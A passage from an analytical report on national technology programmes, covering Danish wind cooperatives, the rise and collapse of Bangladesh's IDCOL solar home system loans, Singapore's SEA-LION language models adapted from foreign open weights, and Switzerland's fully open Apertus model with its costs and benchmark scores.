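| Late 1990s | 50 m | 2,000 m² | 750 kW |
| Late 2000s | 90 m | 6,400 m² | 3,000 kW |
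| Early 2020s | 160 m | 20,000 m² | 4,500 kW |

Manufacturers took about 25 years to reach Growian's capacity, in steps that each increased the swept area by a factor of roughly two or less. Wind supplied 47% of Denmark's electricity in 2019. Vestas is still one of the world's leading manufacturers, and Bonus became part of the German company Siemens.

For two decades, ordinary Danes owned most of the turbines. Groups of neighbours formed cooperatives, and Gipe estimates that about 100,000 households held shares in one. Shares were attractive partly because owners paid no tax on income from a turbine in or next to their municipality, up to a limit based on their household's electricity use. Wind-Works' *Community-Owned Wind Development in Germany, Denmark, and the Netherlands* cites a Danish salesman who said that idealism had driven the early cooperatives but that tax savings drove the later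 ones. In 2001 private individuals owned more than half of Denmark's wind capacity, cooperatives about 20% and utilities 10–15%. Denmark stopped requiring owners to register that year, which makes later changes in ownership harder to follow.

Local ownership then became more difficult. A farmer or a group of neighbours could afford a 22 kW turbine, but one of several megawatts cost too much for most of them. Under a new government, Denmark also stopped subsidising new wind turbines in 2003, and akf (2006), a Danish research institute, reported a radical fall in private investment. Utilities built the large offshore wind farms, partly because the government had ordered them to.

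Opposition to wind farms grew as cooperatives lost their place in new projects, according to *Introducing the lens of markets-in-the-making to transition studies* (Karnøe, Kirkegaard and Caliskan, 2022). The government responded with a renewable energy law that took effect in 2009. Until 2018 the law required developers of onshore wind farms to offer at least 20% of the shares to people living within 4.5 kilometres, who might once have bought a turbine together.

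## Solar home systems in Bangladesh and the arrival of the grid

Owners of small Danish turbines needed the electricity grid to sell their power, but in Bangladesh the grid took customers away from small solar systems. Between 2003 and 2018 the Infrastructure Development Company Limited (IDCOL), a state-owned lender, financed more than four million of these systems for rural homes without mains electricity. The government then extended the grid to almost the whole country within a few years. Sales of the solar systems collapsed, and about 1.2 million customers stopped repaying their loans.

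### What a system supplied

A solar home system has a panel, a battery, a controller that protects the battery, and a few lamps and sockets. The panel charges the battery by day, and the family uses the power in the evening. With about four hours of full sun a day, a 20-watt panel produces about 80 watt-hours, of which perhaps 55 reach the appliances. That is enough to run four 3-watt lamps for four hours and charge a phone. A 50-watt panel can also power a small television for about three hours. Neither panel can run a refrigerator or an irrigation pump.

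Solar home systems mainly replaced kerosene lamps and battery torches, which were too dim for much reading or homework. According to the World Economic Forum's *How solar power is changing lives in Bangladesh* (2015), about 80% of villagers in Pachua, two hours' drive from Dhaka, had benefited from solar power.

Foreign lenders and donors provided $683 million for the programme and domestic sources another $412 million, according to *Learning from Large-Scale Solar Home System Electrification in Bangladesh*, a summary from ESMAP, the World Bank's energy advisory programme. That comes to about $270 per system, averaged over all sizes and years, which gives a rough idea of the price. Many farmers could pay for a treadle pump outright, but few rural families could have paid $270 at once. With 15% down and the rest repaid over three years, the deposit would be about $40 and the instalments about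 $6.40 a month before interest.

### How IDCOL's loans worked

The government set up IDCOL in 1997 to finance medium-sized and large infrastructure. IDCOL moved into home solar at the World Bank's request. *Setting the sun on off-grid solar?* (Hellqvist and Heubaum, 2022) describes this move as "accidental and reluctant", quoting an earlier account.

IDCOL reached households through partner organisations, mostly microfinance institutions that already made small loans in the villages. The partners arranged the equipment and installation, and families paid in instalments over three years. IDCOL lent the partners money to cover their loans to households and paid them a grant for each system, which they passed on as a lower price.

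Hellqvist and Heubaum describe two sets of loan terms for the partners. Under one, a partner paid 6% interest and had twelve years to repay, with nothing due in the first two. Under the other, it paid 6–9% and had six to eight years. Either way, customers repaid the partner much sooner than the partner had to repay IDCOL, so the partner could relend the money to new customers. This helped the programme grow quickly. It also meant that if customers stopped paying, the partner would still owe IDCOL for years.

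The grant was $90 a system in 2003. IDCOL cut it in stages, and by 2013–14 it was $20 for systems under 30 watts. The plan was for the market eventually to work without subsidy. Hellqvist and Heubaum count $696 million from donors, slightly more than ESMAP does. Most of this, $600 million, was cheap loans, and the other $96 million was grants. The grants therefore averaged about $23 a system, close to the top of the range that donors spent on creating the market for each treadle pump.

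Many villagers feared that a solar system would stop working once they had bought it. IDCOL advertised through television, billboards and flyers, and gave new partners training, motorcycles and computers. It also set technical standards and penalised partners that did not meet them. In an article on ESMAP's website, someone who worked on the programme called the penalties crucial to making partners comply.

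IDCOL's first target was to reach 50,000 homes in five years, and it did so in three. At its fastest, the programme installed more than 80,000 systems a month. The total passed 4.1 million by early 2019. Hellqvist and Heubaum estimate that 20 million people, about one Bangladeshi in eight, had solar power in 2018. ESMAP gives a similar total and says the systems served 16% of rural households by 2016. Like India's stove figures, these figures count installations, so fewer systems were probably still working in 2018.

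### Study time, kerosene and income

According to ESMAP, a 2013 evaluation found that children in homes with solar power studied longer and that women took more part in some household decisions. Health also improved, partly because the air indoors was cleaner and partly because families learned about health from television. The cleaner air is consistent with families burning less kerosene.

The evidence is weaker than that from the randomised stove trial in Odisha because families chose whether to buy solar systems. Those who could afford three years of instalments were probably better off and keener on schooling than their neighbours. Researchers can adjust for income and education but not fully for ambition. The World Bank helped fund the programme and also published much of the research on it, including a book by Sadeque, Khandker and colleagues on the systems' effects on household welfare.

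It is less clear whether the systems raised incomes much. A lamp could let a shop stay open later or a tailor work in the evening, and families that bought less kerosene saved money. But the instalments used up some or all of that saving for three years, and the systems were too weak to run a pump or a mill, so they could add little to farm output.

### How the programme collapsed

The World Bank's *Bangladesh Rural Electrification Renewable Energy Development–SHS Project* (2015) still described off-grid renewable energy as the only realistic option in many areas, because scattered settlements and numerous rivers made power lines expensive. About half of rural Bangladeshis had electricity at the time. An IDCOL officer told the World Economic Forum that demand for solar systems was high.

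Two years later, the grid had changed the outlook. The electricity coverage figures below come from Bangladesh's Ministry of Power, Energy and Mineral Resources, the World Bank and the Bangladesh Power Development Board's *Annual Report 2016-2017*. Official coverage may include some homes with only solar power.

| Period | Solar home systems sold | People with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | Rising to 861,000 in 2013, or about 72,000 a month | 47% in 2009 |
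| 2014–2015 | 40,000–50,000 a month in mid-2015 | About 50% of rural people in 2015 |
| 2016–2018 | About 1,000 a month in 2018 | 83% in 2016–17 |
| 2019–2021 | Programme's installations had ended | 99% in 2021 |

Sales had already fallen by a third or more between 2013 and mid-2015. The shrinking grant had raised prices, and some buyers turned to cheaper panels that traders imported and sold outside the programme. Hellqvist and Heubaum report that many of these panels were inefficient and wore out quickly, which made people distrust solar power. Some areas may also have had few potential customers left. The government's separate 500-megawatt solar plan, announced in 2012, seems to have competed less directly with home systems because it covered village mini-grids, rooftops and irrigation.

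In 2015 the government began to extend the grid into areas where IDCOL's partners were selling solar home systems. Energy Bangla's *1.5 Crore Rural Families Have Electricity* reports that the rural electricity board added about 261,000 customers in a single April, probably in 2016, bringing its total to more than 15 million. According to Energy Bangla's *3 Lacs New Electricity Connections Per Year*, a minister told parliament that rural cooperatives had connected 5.6 million customers in 18 months. That is about 311,000 a month, so the "per year" in the headline must be a mistake. The grid gained more rural customers in those 18 months than the solar programme did in its whole life.

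In 2015, the government also began giving away small solar systems through TR-Kabikha, a relief and food-for-work programme for the poor. Families who might have borrowed from one of IDCOL's partners to buy a system now had a reason to wait for a free one or a power line.

People who had already bought a system could see neighbours getting one free, or had a grid connection and little further use for the panel. About 1.2 million of them stopped paying. Only about two million systems were sold from the start of 2013 onwards, so this was probably more than half of the customers who still owed money when the grid expansion began. The partners then struggled to repay IDCOL. If each of the customers who stopped paying owed only $100, their unpaid debt would total $120 million, more than all the donors' grants.

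IDCOL was the partners' only outside source of finance for the systems, and commercial banks had remained reluctant to lend. Like the American appropriate technology programmes, Bangladesh's solar lenders relied on a single backer. The government owned IDCOL and was also giving systems away. One partner, Grameen Shakti, provided about 60% of all the programme's services.

### Failure or bridge

Hellqvist and Heubaum considered the programme close to collapse and blamed the government's uncoordinated policies. IDCOL had meant to create a market of reliable suppliers and lenders that could work without subsidy, but no such market appeared. Hellqvist and Heubaum warned that the collapse endangered the goal of reliable, affordable energy for everyone by 2030. By their count, about 40 million Bangladeshis still had no reliable supply.

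ESMAP instead credits the programme with a significant contribution to near-universal access to electricity. The World Bank thought well enough of it to extend its support to solar irrigation, mini-grids, rooftop panels and solar farms, according to its *Bangladesh solar home systems provide clean energy for 20 million people* (2021). The Bank had a stake in the programme's success, since it had put $726 million into the two projects behind this work. But the original aim, which the Centre for Public Impact quotes, was to "fulfil basic electricity requirement of the off-grid rural people of Bangladesh". That aim no longer applied to people whose village had a working grid connection.

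The value a family got from a system depended largely on when they bought it. If the grid reached a village at the end of 2016, a family that had paid $270 at the start of 2009 would have had eight years of light for about $34 a year, ignoring replacement batteries. A family that bought the same system at the start of 2015 would have had two years of light at $135 a year, and would still have owed a third of the instalments. About three-quarters of all the systems had been sold by early 2014, so on this assumption most buyers got at least three years of use.

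Some buyers got more from their solar systems, because a power line did not guarantee power. Mia reported in *Rural People Getting Less Electricity* that newly connected villages went without electricity for long periods in summer, and that the rural supply was 2,000 megawatts short on one day in April. During these outages, a family with a working battery could still switch on a light. The shortages also explain how the ministry could report 99% coverage in 2021 while Hellqvist and Heubaum counted tens of millions of people without reliable energy.

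The case that the programme succeeded is therefore strong for early buyers and weak for those who bought in its last year or two. The partner organisations did worst, because they were left with the debt after their customers had received the benefits. Treadle pumps left no such debts when cheap engines replaced them.

### What a planner could have done

The solar panels were too small for families to profit from connecting them to the grid and selling their surplus. A 50-watt panel produces about 73 kilowatt-hours a year, worth perhaps $4–7, so it would take many years to cover the cost of an inverter and a meter. Even if all 4.1 million systems had been that size, their combined capacity would have been 205 megawatts, less than 1% of the country's total in 2021. A simple charger that let the battery fill from either the panel or the grid would have been more useful. The system would then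 have been a backup for power cuts, and customers would have had more reason to keep paying for it.

Planners could also have set an end date for each area. The first national power master plan dated from 2010, so the grid's growth was predictable, although the partners did not know which villages would come next. If the rural electricity board had published a list of villages due for connection within three years, partners could have stopped offering three-year loans there and instead rented systems out or moved used panels to villages still waiting for the grid. The list would have been imperfect, because connection dates slip and politicians want to promise lines to everyone, but even a rough date would have helped a family about to borrow. Governments that commission small AI models face a similar question about how soon a cheaper frontier model might replace their own.

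Coordinating the free systems with IDCOL's programme would have been better than cancelling them. The government had good reason to give some systems away, because IDCOL's prices were too high for many poor households. It had much less reason to do so in villages where neighbours were still paying for theirs. Hellqvist and Heubaum also cite research from Uttar Pradesh in India, where households offered a free system were less inclined to upgrade to a larger one. The government could have limited free systems to places that IDCOL's partners did not serve, or given poor families a larger grant through the same partners.

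Finally, the government could have protected the lenders by paying off part of a customer's remaining loan when the grid or a free system arrived early. This would have been reasonable, since the government had decided to provide both. At $100 for each of the 1.2 million customers, it would have cost about 11% of the total the programme raised. A full guarantee would have encouraged partners to lend carelessly and customers to stop paying in the hope of a rescue. The government could have reduced both risks by paying most, but not all, of the debt and waiting until a village's line was carrying power.

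## Singapore's SEA-LION language models

In 2023, AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, began making a family of language models for Southeast Asia called SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). Frontier laboratories were rapidly improving their own models, so Singapore took a risk similar to that of Bangladesh's planners, who paid for small solar systems while the grid was expanding towards them. AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION models itself but has built every later version on open weights from abroad, mostly from American and Chinese companies. This has cost less and worked better, but the programme now depends on what those companies choose to publish.

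### Too little text and too many tokens

According to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*, Leslie Teo, who leads AI products at AI Singapore, said Southeast Asian material made up 0.5% of the training data for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model. The region has more than 600 million people. In one demonstration, someone asked Llama 2 in Thai to explain in Indonesian what ASEAN, the region's association of states, is. The model gave a long answer in English and did not recognise ASEAN.

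Models also process some of the region's scripts inefficiently. A model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list that its developer draws up before pretraining. Most common English words have their own token. If the list contains few pieces of Tamil or Khmer, the software that divides up the text, called the tokenizer, has to break each word into many fragments. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's report on its newest models, found that Nvidia's tokenizer produced about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer.

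Every extra token takes processor time. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the technical notes for a 2026 model, reports a speed of 49 tokens a second on one H100 processor. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes about six seconds, and the same answer split into 1,500 tokens takes about 31. Splitting text into more tokens also lowers quality, because fewer words fit within the model's token limit and the model learns less from each token of training text.

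### From its own pretraining to foreign weights

AI Singapore released its first models in November 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It built its own tokenizer with 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2. Teo told Computer Weekly that the team had used only non-copyrighted data, to spare users legal trouble. For the same reason, it did not adapt Llama 2, whose training data sources Meta had not disclosed.

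Teo put the Southeast Asian share of SEA-LION's own training data at 13%. According to AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b*, the team had about 85 billion tokens of distinct Southeast Asian text and reached that share only by repeating the scarcer languages two to four times, which brought the total to 128 billion out of 980 billion. Vietnamese made up half of the 128 billion, while Lao had only 270 million distinct tokens, each used four times. English made up 58% of the training data, yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in English on which guessing would score 25%.

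In December 2023 the government announced a S$70 million (US$52 million) programme to develop language models. iTnews Asia's *Singapore starts developing LLM model for Southeast Asia* listed strategic autonomy among the programme's benefits. *Singapore Budgets USD52M to Train LLM* (Mah, 2023) reported a plan to extend SEA-LION into a model of 30 to 50 billion parameters that could handle speech as well as text. AI Singapore later released models of about that size, but it did not pretrain them from scratch.

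| Version | Date | Parameters | Starting point | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2023 | 3 and 7 billion | None | Pretraining from scratch |
| 2 | By August 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 (Meta) | Continued pretraining |
| 3 | By April 2025 | 8, 9 and 70 billion | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) | Continued pretraining |
| 3.5 | 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Version 3 on Llama | Fine-tuning for reasoning |
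| 4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 4 to 32 billion | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (Switzerland) | Continued pretraining for the 27-billion model, fine-tuning for the others |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | 27 billion, plus a smaller model | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba), Gemma 4 (Google) | Learning from larger models |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | 30 and 120 billion | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | Continued pretraining, then learning from a larger model |

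The versions up to 4 come from AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, and Montalan (2026), a team member, announced version 4.5.

Teo explained the change of method in SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025). The first phase was meant to prove that local data made a difference. After that, starting from the best open models cut costs and still gave the team the regional languages it wanted. The team quietly dropped the objection to Llama 2's undisclosed data, even though Meta had not published Llama 3's data either.

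The team chose Gemma 2 because its tokenizer covered the region's languages better than others did, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*. It picked Gemma 3 partly because the model could also process images, and found that the tokenizer needed no changes. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3-32B more broadly still, on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). AI Singapore used Google's models both before and after it adopted Qwen, although the headline of TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) made the adoption look like a simple change of supplier.

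### Continued pretraining step by step

Continued pretraining is ordinary pretraining on new text, starting from trained parameters instead of random ones. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *SEA-LION* how they did this with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

SEA-LION's developers gathered web pages in the region's languages, keeping a page only if an automatic language detector agreed with its label. They then ran small trials of 10 billion tokens each to find the best mixture, and settled on 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% computer code. They included English to limit "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

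The main run used 200 billion tokens and took about ten days on eight rented Amazon machines. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, peaked at a sixth of the level used for the first SEA-LION, so the new text overwrote less of what Gemma had already learned. After this step, the model scored 7.2 points higher than the original Gemma 2 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's regional benchmark.

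The team then fine-tuned the model on about 9.5 million question-answer pairs, mostly in English and about mathematics, code and reasoning, which brought its score to 56.6. A second round used 7.3 million pairs, including about 5 million in Southeast Asian languages that larger models from Google and Alibaba had written. This raised the score to 66.7. Next, the team merged the model with related ones, including Google's chat version of Gemma 2, by combining their parameters. The merge recovered some lost abilities and raised the score to 69.3. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by a final merge, left the score about the same.

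Google's chat version had scored 55.3, so the whole process added 14 points. The average on six English tests also rose, from 28.9 to 35.4. The same method raised Llama 3.1's score from 41.5 to 61.8. Choosing Gemma over Llama was therefore worth almost 14 points before any adaptation, about as much as all the later work on Gemma added.

Training on more regional text did not guarantee a better result. Sailor 2, a rival family of models, was trained on 400 billion tokens in 13 Southeast Asian languages, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), compared with about 110 billion for SEA-LION. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored only 43.1 in AI Singapore's test.

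The published figures allow a rough comparison of processor time:

| Model | Tokens in pretraining or continued pretraining | Processor-hours for that stage | Processor-hours for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 7 billion | 980 billion | 135,000 (A100) | Not included |
| Version 3, 9 billion, on Gemma 2 | 200 billion | 15,400 (H100) | 1,350 (H100) |
| Version 4.8, 30 billion | 150 billion | 3,700 (H200) | About 860 (H200) |
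| Version 4.8, 120 billion | 33.5 billion | 6,000 (H200) | About 2,700 (H200) |

The newer processors are several times faster, so comparing hours overstates the saving. Multiplying tokens by parameters gives a fairer comparison, which shows that version 3 needed about a quarter of the computing of version 1. The version 4.8 models need little computing for their size because they use only a tenth of their parameters for each token.

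At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the 16,700 hours for version 3 would cost about $50,000, a tiny part of the S$70 million national budget. That excludes trial runs, data and staff. The budget also had to pay for training researchers and for MERaLiON, a separate speech and language model, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. Adaptation reduced the need for processors but evidently not for staff, since AI Singapore credited 20 people on the first 7-billion-parameter model and 41 on version 4.8.

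### What the regional benchmark shows

Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) developed SEA-HELM to test models on Southeast Asia's languages and cultures, because most existing tests were in English. It tests translation, grammar, following instructions, conversation, safety and cultural knowledge, and native speakers help to write and check the questions. It covered five languages at first and now covers seven. Each language counts equally towards a model's average score, so Burmese counts as much as Indonesian (AI Singapore, 2025).

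AI Singapore runs the test and makes some of the models tested. It has changed the questions over time, so scores from different years are not comparable. The results below date from 15 September 2026 and come from the version 4.8 report.

| Language | Nvidia, 30 billion | SEA-LION, 30 billion | Nvidia, 120 billion | SEA-LION, 120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
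| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The larger model gained 14 points on average, and about three-fifths of that gain came from Burmese and Tamil. Indonesian, which has far more speakers than either, gained only 2.3 points. Nvidia's model was already fairly good at it. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* reports that retraining Gemma 3 on public Indonesian text helped less than finding text the model had probably not seen. As foreign developers improve their coverage of the more widely spoken languages, AI Singapore has less to add there. However, the adapted 120-billion-parameter model scored lower than Nvidia's on safety in Indonesian and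 Filipino.

These results compare SEA-LION only with Nvidia's models, so they do not show whether a Thai speaker would get better answers from SEA-LION or from the models frontier laboratories were renting out in September 2026. Earlier rankings do not show this either. Alibaba Cloud announced in November 2025 that the Qwen version ranked first, but only among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The version built on Gemma 3 ranked fourth of 55 models.

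The last direct comparison with a leading laboratory's model came from a 2023 study by researchers mainly at the National University of Singapore, which hosts AI Singapore. Computer Weekly reports that the first 7-billion-parameter SEA-LION model came second to OpenAI's GPT-4 in reasoning and in translation into Indonesian, and beat it at judging the sentiment of a text. That result is too old to show much about how SEA-LION compares with today's leading models. Any advantage it now has over them is more likely to be in Burmese or Tamil than in Indonesian. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, a government minister's speech, Tan (2025) called SEA-LION a base model grounded in the region and "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

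### Who uses SEA-LION

The Singaporean IT firm NCS and the Indonesian online marketplace Tokopedia were the first companies to announce trials of SEA-LION. By late 2025, NCS and the marketing software company Good Bards were offering it to their clients, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. AWARE, a Singaporean women's rights group, and the National Institute of Education were also using it. A developer competition attracted 235 teams. One winner, from Indonesia, built a small server that brings AI and lessons to schools that have no internet connection.

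The most ambitious example is a service that would let migrant workers in Thailand file complaints in their own language. In early 2026, Thian wrote in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that SEA-LION had already helped migrant workers there resolve legal disputes. But at the late 2025 summit, a UN Women consultant had described what was probably the same project as a proof of concept, and said SEA-LION would be added when the project moved to deployment.

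None of these accounts gives a number of users, so download counts are the nearest substitute. In August 2026, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 17 variants with about 7,600 downloads in total. Hugging Face normally counts downloads over the past 30 days. Like India's count of installed stoves, download counts are a poor measure of use, since one download may serve thousands of customers or none. Better measures would be the number of requests answered each month and the share of organisations still using the model a year after a trial.

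### What Singapore still depends on

Once AI Singapore has downloaded a model's open weights, the original developer cannot switch the model off. A version compressed to run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory also needs no foreign cloud service. Teo described such small, efficient models as the programme's current priority.

Licences limit this freedom to varying degrees. AI Singapore uses the permissive MIT licence where it can, but a model built on Llama may carry Meta's restrictions on commercial use, and Google attaches its own terms to some Gemma models. Qwen has caused fewer licensing problems, and AI Singapore released the 2026 model based on it under the MIT licence.

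The developer's technical choices are harder to avoid. For version 4.8, AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer, even though it was very inefficient for some scripts, because replacing it would have meant altering parts of the pretrained model. The report concludes that, because of the tokenizer, adding more Tamil or Burmese text may bring diminishing returns. The large gain in Tamil shows that progress is possible with a poor tokenizer, but the Burmese score of 31 is still low.

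AI Singapore also relies on foreign models as teachers. Version 4.5 learned from a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, and version 4.8 from an Nvidia model with 550 billion. In one part of SEA-HELM, an open model from OpenAI judges the answers. Even the first SEA-LION, which used no foreign weights, ran on Nvidia processors in Amazon's cloud, with advice from Amazon's engineers.

If companies stopped publishing open weights, the existing models would still work and AI Singapore could keep fine-tuning them, but they would fall behind, slowly at first and then badly. Returning to its own pretraining would be very expensive. Qwen3-32B took about 168 times as much computing as the first 7-billion-parameter SEA-LION model, judged by tokens times parameters. Training it on the 256 processors AI Singapore used in 2023 would have taken ten years. Processors ten times as fast would still need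 a year, and the result would only match a model from 2025.

AI Singapore protects itself mainly by using several suppliers. By early 2026 it had built on models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Switzerland's Apertus project, and Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships, told Thian that it would add more. It added Nvidia in September. If one company stops publishing models or changes its licence, the team can move its regional data and benchmark to another model. Having several suppliers would help less if many of them stopped at once, for instance because open models were no longer commercially useful to them. Apertus might survive such a change because public institutions paid for it and published its data, but AI Singapore has so far adapted only the version with 8 billion parameters.

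The case for adaptation is still strong on the evidence so far. According to Alibaba Cloud, AI Singapore trained the Qwen version on just over 100 billion additional tokens, about 0.3% of what Alibaba had already used. Singapore could not have paid for Alibaba's training on a S$70 million budget. The small model it pretrained itself scored barely above chance on an English knowledge test. *For Southeast Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, argues that the region needs AI that stays affordable, locally relevant and available, whoever builds the best model. By that standard, adapting several foreign models makes more sense than pretraining one weaker national model.

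Singapore has gained models that suit its needs better and secure access to the ones it already has, but much less control than the word "autonomy" suggested in 2023. It also has a team, a body of regional text and a test, all of which it can use with whichever open model comes next. All three depend on public money, which the National Research Foundation, a government body, was still providing in September 2026.

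## Switzerland's Apertus language model

Two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre pretrained a national model, Apertus, whereas AI Singapore stopped pretraining its own models after its first attempt. The Swiss institutions published nearly everything they used to make Apertus. Researchers value this openness, and a few Swiss institutions use the model in their daily work. But Apertus trails foreign open-weight models of the same size, even on questions about Switzerland.

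### Builders and versions

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023. Their partner is the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. On 2 September 2025 they released Apertus, Latin for "open", in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use.

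The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 trillion tokens of training text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The team kept most languages at their natural frequency on the web, so many contributed very little text, and the model does not necessarily speak all of them. Fine-tuning covered 149 languages and the tests covered 94. In a 2026 presentation, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Imanol Schlag, one of the three project leaders, claimed only that the model could converse in "dozens of languages".

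Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, was made by continuing the pretraining of the first version, and it can also process images and audio. According to Hack Apertus, a series of developer competitions, it accepts up to 262,000 tokens at a time, four times as many as before. In May, Schlag had promised a much larger version 2.0 by the end of the year. By September the date had slipped to 2027, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* In November the project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, still listed 1.5 as the newest version.

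### What full openness adds to open weights

A fully open model comes with the recipe that the developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen mostly keep to themselves.

| What the developers publish | Typical open-weight model | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Run the model and fine-tune it |
| Training code | In part | Check the method, or train another model the same way |
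| Data sources and filtering scripts | No | Find out whether a website or a test question was in the training data; rebuild the data with other filters |
| Intermediate versions | Seldom | See when a skill or a bias appeared; restart training from an earlier point with different text |

Openness also helps other developers avoid repeating failures. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply and they had to go back. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole training run, so for most of them openness means being able to inspect the model and change parts of it.

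According to the published data recipe, the Apertus team removed text that website owners did not want AI developers to use, even if it had been collected before they objected. Website owners can use a small file, robots.txt, to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force when they collected a page. The Apertus team instead looked up the January 2025 rules for the million largest English sources and the million largest in other languages, then applied them to all pages collected since 2013 and deleted the text they blocked. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.

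The method has gaps. If a site had gone offline or had no such file, the team treated its text as usable. An owner's opt-out also does not cover copies on other people's sites. But owners can check how the team treated their text, which is impossible with Qwen or Llama.

The team also tried to stop the model from memorising repeated passages word for word. It used the Goldfish objective, which skips about 2% of tokens when updating the model's parameters. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is skipped, so exact copies of a passage all have the same gaps and the model never learns to fill them.

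To test this, the researchers planted 10,672 passages from old books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. The average overlap was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the model had never seen. The overlap was 0.7 or more in 22 cases, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which exist on the web in many slightly different layouts. A different line break changes which words are left out, so one copy supplies words missing from another. The same could happen with a popular song. The planted passages are public, so others can repeat the test.

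### What it cost

The main training run for the 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million processor-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia processors. That is roughly 360 times the processor time AI Singapore needed to adapt Gemma 2. At the same assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the Apertus run would have cost about $18 million.

The Swiss team paid no rent because Alps already existed as a general research machine. Alps has 10,752 of these processors, which could supply about 94 million processor-hours a year, so the run used about 6% of one year's capacity. If Alps lasts five years, Apertus's proportional share of the purchase price is a little over 1%. The extra cost was mainly electricity. The team estimated that the run used about 5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost about CHF 1 million at an assumed CHF 0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

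However, other researchers could have used the hours. The initiative has over 20 million processor-hours a year on Alps, according to Galaxus' *ETH and EPFL present their own AI model*. That is about a fifth of the machine's capacity. The initiative shares these hours with other projects and gave out 8.5 million in one round, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about this allocation. A country without such a machine would have to rent or buy one, so it could not treat the computing as nearly free.

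Money for staff is scarcer than computing time. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* announced CHF 20 million for the initiative for 2025–2028. That is CHF 5 million a year, enough for 25 people at an assumed CHF 200,000 each. The technical report names 102 people, including a core team of 17, so the universities and the supercomputing centre probably paid many of them from their ordinary budgets. In 2025 EPFL advertised CHF 2 million for staff and research costs in the initiative's projects. In the 2026 call, applicants could get such money only in exceptional cases, up to CHF 200,000, but they could still request more than 500,000 processor-hours.

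### Results at release

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other open models. The table shows percentage scores for four chat versions. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is also fully open, while Llama and Qwen have open weights only.

| Test | Apertus, 70 billion | OLMo 2, 32 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
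| General knowledge, in English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, in 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Programming and mathematics | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

In the last row, Llama scored higher than the large Apertus on questions about Switzerland. This is awkward for a national model, since Meta did not build Llama with a special focus on the country. The small Apertus scored 63.1 on the Swiss questions, ahead of the similarly sized Llama 3.1 (60.0) and Qwen3 (60.7). Both sizes of Apertus did well in Romansh, a Swiss national language with little text online. When translating one variety of it into German, the large model scored 44.7 on a 100-point measure of similarity to a human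 translation, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3.

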